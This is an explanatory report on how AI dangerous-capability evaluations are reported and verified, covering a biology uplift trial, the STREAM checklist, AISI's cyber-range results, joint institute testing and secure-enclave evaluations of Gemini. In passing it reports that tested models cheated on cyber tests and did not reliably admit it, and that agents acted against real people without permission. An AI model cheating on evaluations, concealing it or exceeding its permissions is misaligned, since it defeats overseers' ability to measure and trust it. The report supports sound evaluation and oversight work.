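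The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the design is public. Of the 77 people with AI models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 without. That is four people against five. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is

0.052 − 0.066 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ −0.014 ± 0.075

or from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people finish, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group.

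Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

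These results limit what can be inferred from o3 outperforming the virologists, because models of the same generation did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. They are consistent with Anthropic's decision to treat its 2026 models as having reached CB-1, since those models are more capable and the trial could have missed an important effect. They have little bearing on CB-2, because a trial with novices is a poor test of whether a model could replace a leading specialist.

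The trial also shows that researchers can publish the sample size, control group, measures and statistical plan of a study of dangerous capabilities. But a developer cannot run a trial this long for every model. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in 2026, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

### Why secrecy can be justified

Anyone who wants the questions published has to consider readers skilled enough to misuse them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The wording does not establish that anyone was building a weapon, but it suggests that developers have to consider trained scientists as well as curious amateurs.

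A test can help such people even if they never see a complete answer. The choice of questions may reveal which steps experts consider hardest, or draw attention to a pathogen that an attacker had overlooked. An attacker could use scores for each step to choose a model and learn where it makes mistakes. Jailbreaks in the prompts are also hazardous. Details that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, much as a graph and some summary statistics revealed test data in the earthquake competition.

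This is a strong reason to withhold questions, answers, jailbreaks and detailed breakdowns of results, but a weak reason to withhold the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the experts' average score or the margin of error. Knowing that four microbiologists graded 48 questions and agreed on most of them brings an attacker no closer to a weapon, but it lets readers judge much better how far to trust the result.

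### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM turns this distinction into a checklist of 28 items for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The table covers all 28, and its last column describes what an attacker might gain from an answer.

| Part of the report | What the developer should state | Possible danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and the kind of attack at issue; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer | The sample may need redaction |
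| Construction and grading | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how the authors wrote and checked the answer key | Parts of the answer key |
| Human graders, if any | Who they were; how they worked; how far they agreed | None, if they stay anonymous |
| AI grader, if any | Which model it was; its instructions; how its grades compared with those of people or other AI graders | Parts of the instructions |
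| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards in force and how the tester adapted to them; the methods for drawing out the model's best performance | Jailbreaks |
| Performance | The average or best score; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Scores for each step of an attack |
| Human baseline, if any | Who took part and how the tester recruited them; their scores and how their test differed from the model's; how the tester drew out their best performance | None |
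| No human baseline | Why one would be unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison | None |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; which results would have changed it, and whether the developer fixed them in advance; predictions about near-future models; the time allowed for interpreting the results before release; notable disagreements | Little |

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to score two real reports, to see whether their scores would be similar. A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller one. The information must appear in the developer's report itself, so a link to the original paper on a test does not count.

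In an invented example of a redacted sample question, the name of the pathogen and every step of the procedure are blacked out. The reader still learns that the model had to describe genetic changes, laboratory steps and ways to check the result, and that the question was slightly harder than the median. This is enough to tell whether the question tests planning or memorised facts.

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This applies to proprietary methods as well as hazardous information, so STREAM is more lenient with companies than ISED. The concession is reasonable because the company still has to show its method to an independent body.

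STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test, although readers would then be able to see that it was bad. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, and both organisations could expect more work if developers sought outside confirmation. This gives them an interest in its adoption, but most of the items are ordinary requirements for a scientific report.

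### How three system cards measured up

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people independently judged most of the tests, and all three authors discussed the disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies, which could object before publication.

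| Report | Items at least partly met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3, test of laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some items apply only to certain kinds of test. The companies did better as a group than any of them did alone. For 16 of 23 items, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight items at least one report met the full requirement. A developer could improve its reporting considerably by adopting practices its competitors already use.

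Gemini's report gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human scores for six of its tests, the model was ahead of the experts on three and perhaps level with them on the other three. A chart comparing Gemini only with older Gemini models gives a different impression. The comparison with experts needs some caution, however, because they took the virology test in its harder format.

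Every report failed to meet the same seven items. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete results that would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may have withheld some details about questions and elicitation because publishing them would be dangerous, though they could have redacted the reports or sought outside confirmation. That danger does not explain why they left out the results that would have changed their conclusions, since a developer can say, without describing any pathogen, that a score above 60% would have led it to add safeguards. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how it would combine the results into a finding.

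The study provides a baseline rather than an assessment of current practice, since all three reports came out before STREAM and the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose the reports partly because they were unusually detailed, which left out companies that disclosed less. The Mythos 5.1 review, published more than a year later, still calls for scores at larger budgets and outside confirmation, so at least some of the gaps have persisted.

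### Public, trusted bodies and developers

ISED starts from a presumption in favour of openness and distinguishes three audiences by the information each one needs.

| Audience | What ISED would share | How this could apply to a weapons test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Enough to understand and assess the result without enabling misuse | Sample size, graders, baselines, uncertainty, redacted examples |
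| Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations | More sensitive information, under controls | Full questions, answer key, transcripts, elicitation methods |
| The developer of the model | Detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can fix them | Successful jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced |

ISED wants evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest, even if they withhold other details. If an AI model did the grading, they should also say how far people checked its work. Evaluators can disclose all of this in a few pages without including the dangerous material.

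ISED designed its tiers for all evaluators, but they work differently when a developer tests its own model. The developer already has everything in the third tier and decides what goes into the first. The second tier is the only one in which anyone independent sees the questions, and ISED's advice does not require developers to use that tier.

Access also achieves little if the trusted body can say only that it has seen the material. It could regrade a random sample of answers, check whether the experts were qualified and rerun a few questions with a larger budget. It could then publish how many errors it found and whether they affect the threshold finding, without disclosing any question. Government institutes that already test unreleased models are obvious candidates. Their terms should be at least as good as those Krewski's team had for the Six Cities records, under which the original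 researchers could comment on the results but not edit them.

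## Government tests on a private cyber range and in joint exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. One of its private tests uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a complete attack. Like NIST when it tests face recognition, AISI doesn't sell what it tests, so it gains nothing from a high score. But AISI builds the range, runs the models and reports the scores itself, so the test would meet the access condition only if somebody else checked it.

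### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones. It describes the scaffold as a standard ReAct-style agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools.

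AISI has published a longer description of the range in a technical paper. It has good reason to withhold a full solution, to prevent misuse and avoid contamination.

Before April 2026 no model had completed all 32 steps. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and later a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development). It reports the newer results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

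| Model | Completed attempts | Average steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

AISI concludes from the first completions that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The range has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

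### Three completions against six

The later checkpoint completed the range twice as often as the first, but ten attempts each are too few to show that it was better. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It takes the total of nine completions in 20 attempts as given and assumes that both checkpoints were equally good. The probability that exactly k of the nine completions belong to the first checkpoint is then

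P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 3 this is 25,200 / 167,960, or about 15%. Adding the probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 gives 18.5%, and a gap in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

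The later checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the first checkpoint had never done. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21 for that comparison. AISI may well be right that the later checkpoint was stronger, but the completion counts are weak evidence for it.

The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 tied with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and had three fewer completions than the later one. Neither comparison can establish which company's model is better.

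The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of completions, because it distinguishes an attempt that stopped at step 30 from one that stopped at step 5. It can still mislead, since a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before that equipment. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

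### How the budget affects the score

AISI measured the gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites on its own cyber ranges, by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If the percentage refers to steps completed, a model that averaged ten steps would average almost 16 with the larger budget. The size of the gain is uncertain because AISI gave several older models 10 or 15 attempts with the smaller budget but only five with the larger one. AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

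AISI uses a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, for its separate collection of short cyber tasks. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but keeps them to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth every time without the limit. In another post on computing budgets, AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the short tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The range is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than the short tasks are.

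OpenAI also wants reports to give the expected cost per success. Ten attempts on The Last Ones use at most a billion tokens, so the first Mythos checkpoint used at most about 333 million tokens per completion. An attacker who can afford several attempts may not care that most of them fail.

### Did the models complete the range honestly?

In July 2026 AISI published a study of how often models cheat in its cyber tests. It found that every model it checked tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

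These rates cover many cyber tests, so they do not show how many completions of The Last Ones were genuine. With only three completions, a single invalid one would cut the success rate by a third. AISI could remove the doubt without publishing the transcripts, by reporting how many of the completed attempts its staff had read and whether they found any shortcuts.

### One open model and three institutes

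In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes separately ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model, so no developer controlled access to it. The institutes belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

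| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Prompt for SQuAD2.0 | Four worked examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software extracted a final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected result was within 0.2 points of the American one.

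The American institute had reported a margin of error of only half a point, from which readers could not have inferred that another competent team could get a result 6.5 points lower. Neither the questions nor the model was secret, but the institutes still needed one another's logs to find the cause of the difference. If each had published only a score and a short description, readers would have had little chance of finding it.

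The British and American results still differed by 1.6 points. If the stated margins are standard errors, which seems likely from the size of the test, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. The British institute used different worked examples, which may explain part of the gap.

On SQuAD2.0 the institutes varied their prompts deliberately to see how much difference it would make. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

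F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's. The exercise cannot show whether the step-by-step reasoning or the detailed instructions mattered more, because the American institute changed both. A fourth run with basic instructions and step-by-step reasoning would have separated the two effects. All three SQuAD2.0 scores are correct, since each measures the same model with a different amount of elicitation.

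Looking for mistakes only when results differ can miss errors that all three institutes share. If they had all used the same faulty program to extract the answers, they would have agreed on a wrong score and had no reason to investigate. Using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, gave some protection against this.

### Later exercises and the missing American partner

The second joint exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise. In the first exercise, only the American institute had run the multilingual test, so there were no other results to compare with its own. It had used English examples for all 14 languages. The network had concluded that native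 speakers should help with such tests.

A third exercise, in July 2025, moved from questions and answers to testing agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, among the participants.

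In February 2026 the network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds that they had not settled what information evaluators should share about tests of dangerous capabilities. Agreement on repeatability is therefore strongest for public benchmarks, which are the least difficult case.

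### What the new guidance asks evaluators to record

Two documents from 2026 turn these lessons into detailed advice. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmark tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and takes three principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should be reasonable.

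Both documents treat elicitation ("performance optimisation" in the NIST draft) as an experiment that needs its own records. The network's document calls for records of more than the model version, code and settings.

| Subject | What the evaluator should record | What an auditor could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the benchmark claims to measure and how that relates to the aim of the test | Whether the conclusion goes beyond the test |
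| Elicitation | Each change to the prompt or settings, the reason for it and its effect; settings that the evaluator tried and dropped | Whether the evaluator chose a flattering setup |
| Division of the questions | Which questions the evaluator used for tuning and which for the final score | Whether the evaluator tuned the setup on the final questions |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on; any jailbreak and its effect | Whether refusals lowered the score |
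| Scoring | The number of trials, the rule for combining them and the AI grader's own logs | Whether grading errors changed the result |
| Type of run | Whether each log comes from debugging, tuning or the final test | Whether the evaluator left out an unwelcome run |

These records would have shortened the search for the GSM8K discrepancy. The 2024 exercise also prompted the institutes to discuss preregistration, in which researchers fix their plans before they collect data. The 2026 document describes preregistration as best practice and says evaluators should even draft and approve their reports before they begin work with the model.

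The network asks evaluators to report some of this information, such as the purpose of the test, the reasoning effort and any signs that a model recognised the test. It also asks them to keep the full logs, but they could follow all of its advice without showing the logs to anyone. Keeping the logs still makes a later audit possible, whereas the American Cancer Society had destroyed many of the records that its auditors needed.

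The document covers automated question-and-answer tests and leaves agents largely to other guides, including the NIST draft. Many of its recommendations would suit The Last Ones, but it does not explain how to document a scaffold or a simulated network. The international network plans guidance with a particular focus on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

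### Who grants access and who may edit the results

AISI depends on developers for access to commercial models. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and also lists agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers give it configurations that customers cannot buy. In a report on an incident during its cyber tests, AISI says that the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, are normally switched off for such tests.

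This access makes AISI's tests more informative than an outsider's, but it is voluntary, so the developer has leverage because it can refuse to share its next model. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason. The public could judge this better if AISI published the terms. Its two posts with the completion counts do not state whether Anthropic or OpenAI could review, edit or delay them. METR disclosed OpenAI's right to review its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI could add a similar statement in a few sentences.

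Developers can also influence the method. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. The advice is useful because a developer knows its model well, but an evaluator should still report which parts of the setup came from the developer.

A government has interests of its own, even if it sells no models. CAISI (2026) says that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. In July 2026, it and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 against six completions and 0.02 against seven.

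A sceptic could also check part of this assessment without seeing the range, because the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome in any of its 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. Running a public benchmark alongside a secret one is an easy way to let others test a government's claim about a foreign competitor.

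AISI has also published findings that reflect badly on its own work. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. That disclosure is better evidence of independence than a favourable report on a partner's model would be, although AISI still decides which findings to release.

### Has a second body rerun the secret test?

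The Kimi K3 assessment is the most promising example, because two governments put their names to results from The Last Ones. But CAISI does not say which institute ran the range or whether both did, so one may have only reviewed the other's results. The two countries' institutes also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, but joint testing does not necessarily mean that either institute repeated the other's tests. The two institutes do not appear to have published separate results for the same model on the same secret range.

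AISI's short cyber tasks provide a looser check. In February 2026, AISI estimated from these tasks that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's own estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two agree fairly well. The agreement is more impressive because the estimates come from different private tasks and testers, but both depend partly on experts' guesses about how long the tasks take people. Similar trends also cannot confirm any particular model's score.

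For a real rerun, AISI could give CAISI a copy of the range, and both institutes could test the same checkpoint with the same scaffold and budget. They should agree beforehand on what would count as a discrepancy, because completion counts vary by chance. If the model's true success rate were 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time, even if neither institute made a mistake. They would learn more by comparing how often the model reached each of the nine milestones and by reading each other's logs, as the institutes did in 2024.

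More people could leak the range if it were shared with another government, but a joint test may already require sharing it. Whichever institute conducts the test, it is harder to keep it from the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers.

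## Testing Gemini inside a secure enclave

A tester who runs a commercial model on its developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep the questions. In August 2026 Google and four partners announced a Gemini test that required much less trust. The Gemini model ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The enclave hid the testers' prompts from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from the testers.

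### Two evaluations of a small model

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on general release for about a year. AVERI ran one with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by MLCommons. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI as a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated both runs.

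The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AILuminate counts how often a model gives an unacceptable answer, so it measures the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The same method could protect a capability evaluation, but the pilot did not include one.

Testers could also keep their prompts secret by running the model on their own computers, but developers guard the weights of their leading models closely. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has protected a benchmark by giving an outside tester unencrypted copies of such weights. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect enclaves to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments. An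 enclave doesn't help if the developer already has the questions, as OpenAI does for most of FrontierMath.

### From encrypted memory to a released result

The method relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The full procedure has six steps.

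1. The enclave starts and encrypts its memory. The chip creates a new key each time, keeps it inside the hardware and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who opened the machine and copied its memory would get unreadable data.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. Each layer, from the firmware to the application, hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This signed list is an attestation report.
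3. Outsiders work out which hashes to expect. A hash by itself shows only that some fixed program is running. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.
4. Each party verifies the report for itself. It sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes, and uploads its data over an encrypted connection only if everything matches.
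5. Each party reviews the code that the other has uploaded. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand. It then shuts down.

In principle either party can launch the enclave, and the one that does gets a single special power, which is to switch it off.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, prints the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each checks the signed hash, enters a balance and reads the answer. The scheme works because both can read the whole program. But Google did not want to show outsiders all the code that runs Gemini, and a tester may not want to reveal its grading method.

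### Approving code that one cannot read

PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code and restricts what the hidden parts may do. A language model mostly performs standard operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which open-source libraries provide. The parties agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data over a network. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden code uses nothing else. AVERI could therefore approve code without reading all of it and still know that the code could not send AVERI's prompts to Google.

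This check protects secrets better than it guarantees an honest test. Hidden code could contain an extra filter that replaces dangerous answers with refusals. The filter could pass the check by using only permitted operations, and the tester would then be measuring a safer system than the one Google's customers use. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but Trask and colleagues describe no way for AVERI to confirm that the model in the enclave was the same as the public one.

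Because the results leave the enclave, a dishonest tester could also write grading code that hides pieces of the model's weights in them. The model's owner has to check that the tester's code cannot do this, or allow out only results too small to carry much information. The paper's general diagram shows the tester receiving only summary statistics, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted and read the model's full answers.

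### Who must not collude

An enclave still requires trust. In the general design, its secrets are safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break in. The manufacturer also has to protect its certification keys, and nobody outside can rebuild the lowest layer of the chip's software, which is closed-source. The pilot required further assumptions because Google filled several roles.

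| Party | Its part in the pilot | What the testers had to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel and NVIDIA | Made the processor and the graphics chip | They protect their keys and help nobody break in |
| Google's cloud business | Supplied the computer and its operating system; signed and verified the attestation report | It signs only accurate reports |
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the weights and partly hidden code | The code does not leak prompts or alter the model's behaviour |
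| OpenMined | Wrote PySyft, which is open source | The software has no flaw that reviewers missed |

Trask and colleagues admit three shortcomings. First, some proprietary code stayed in the enclave because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect this code nor check it against the list. Second, the operating system's source code is public and Google publishes the expected hashes, but each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the source cannot reproduce the hash. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

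Each shortcoming weakens the protection against Google in particular, the company AVERI's prompts most needed protection from. For example, AVERI could confirm that the operating system matched the hash Google had published, but not that the hash belonged to the published source code. The pilot therefore gives strong protection against an accidental leak, such as prompts that end up in a log and later in training data, but weaker protection against a company determined to cheat. An accidental leak was probably the greater danger here, because Google had little to gain from stealing safety prompts for an old, inexpensive model. Cheating would be a greater danger if a secret test could block the release of Google's best model.

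The testers could have removed part of the problem by renting the enclave from one of Google's competitors and using an attestation service that Google did not run. Google would then have had to collude with another company to read the prompts. But it would also have had to send its encrypted weights to a rival's data centre, which it might well have refused to do.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

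OpenMined had tried the procedure in 2024 with the UK institute AISI and Anthropic, using public stand-ins for the secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of AISI's confidential tests.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
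| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test material | Five rows of public data | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud company | Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the data | Google, which owned the model |
| Attestation | Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google's services |
| Model's code | Visible to the tester | Partly hidden |

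The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements of its own chip, not from the pilot.

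OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not achieve its main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other. The 2026 pilot did, but under less favourable conditions, because the model's owner hid part of its code and kept the test on its own cloud. In 2024, the testers could read all the code, and the cloud company had no secrets of its own to protect.

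Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips that constantly exchange data, and the report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of these exchanges could reveal facts about a model. Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters as the next step. CAISI, the American institute, plans to use OpenMined's software in its work on secure evaluations and to draw on that experience in developing voluntary standards.

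### A test without a published score

The technical paper gives no scores and does not state how many prompts the testers used. It identifies the AILuminate standard as version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. AVERI's own report does not supply the missing details. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers alone and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Neither AVERI nor Google published a score for the model.

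The public result could have been a single grade, which would reveal no prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that AILuminate compares a system's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, which combines the two safest small open models. A system is graded "Good" if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, "Fair" if it is more than 1.5 and up to 3 times, and "Poor" if it is more than 3 times. In an invented example, if the reference system gave unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts and Gemini to 4%, Gemini's grade would be "Fair".

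The pilot was meant to try out a method, so withholding the score is defensible. But the public has only a description of the procedure, while Google also has the finding about Gemini. AVERI's staff graded the answers after decrypting them, so the attestation covers how Gemini produced the answers but not how AVERI graded them. OpenMined reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Google therefore could not check a grade it disagreed with, which is unusual for a developer.

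Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an employer, including the first author, who also belongs to OpenMined. Google was one of OpenMined's early funders. Brundage has said that AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts model credits from several companies, including Google DeepMind. These ties are a reason to want an evaluation by people who did not help develop the method, but not a reason to doubt the description of the mechanism, especially since the paper discloses its main weaknesses.

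The results of such audits may soon become more public. MINT Research reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them.

### A true record of a faulty test

An attestation can prove that a particular program ran on particular data, but not that the test questions were good. If the invented developer whose model answered 61% of 200 biology questions correctly had run the test in an enclave, the attestation report would confirm that 122 answers matched the key. It would do so even if 20 of the key's answers were wrong, because the hash check shows only that the key is unchanged.

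| Possible fault | What an enclave does about it |
| --- | --- |
| The developer copies the questions during the test | Prevents it, if the parties that have to be trusted are honest |
| Someone invents or alters the score | Exposes it, if the grading takes place inside and the signature covers the result |
| The tester misstates the scaffold or the budget | Exposes it, if the signed record includes them |
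| The questions leaked before the test | Nothing |
| The answer key contains errors | Nothing |
| The scaffold draws out too little of the model's ability | Nothing |
| The developer tests five variants and reports one | Nothing, unless a public log records every run |

An enclave could have settled part of the argument over o3's two FrontierMath scores. A signed record of OpenAI's run would have identified the model version, scaffold and token limit, and an independent auditor could have inspected them later. The record would not have shown that 42% of the problems contained errors.

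Enclaves might make faulty questions harder to find, because a developer that never sees the questions cannot point out a wrong answer in the key. A tester that uses an enclave therefore has more reason to let an independent expert check a sample of its questions.

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also help with tests of very capable models. They speculate that if a model altered its scaffold or its own weights, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This would require the enclave to keep checking its software during the test, but the measurements they describe take place as each layer loads, and they warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its hash. Agents are also harder to test this way, because they often need the internet or other machines, while the enclave's security depends on cutting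 off most connections.

### Attestable Audits and its costs

In the Gemini pilot, only the parties could verify the attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that lets outsiders verify the result. The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. The auditor and the developer then load the test and the model into an enclave, which computes one overall score and signs a statement linking that score to hashes of the model, the grading code and the questions. Anyone can read this statement in a public log.

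The developer later runs the model for customers in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed confirmation that it was produced by the model with the published score. This would expose a developer that submitted an unusually safe version for testing and sold a different one. It would also require the developer to run its customer service for the model in enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than a single test.

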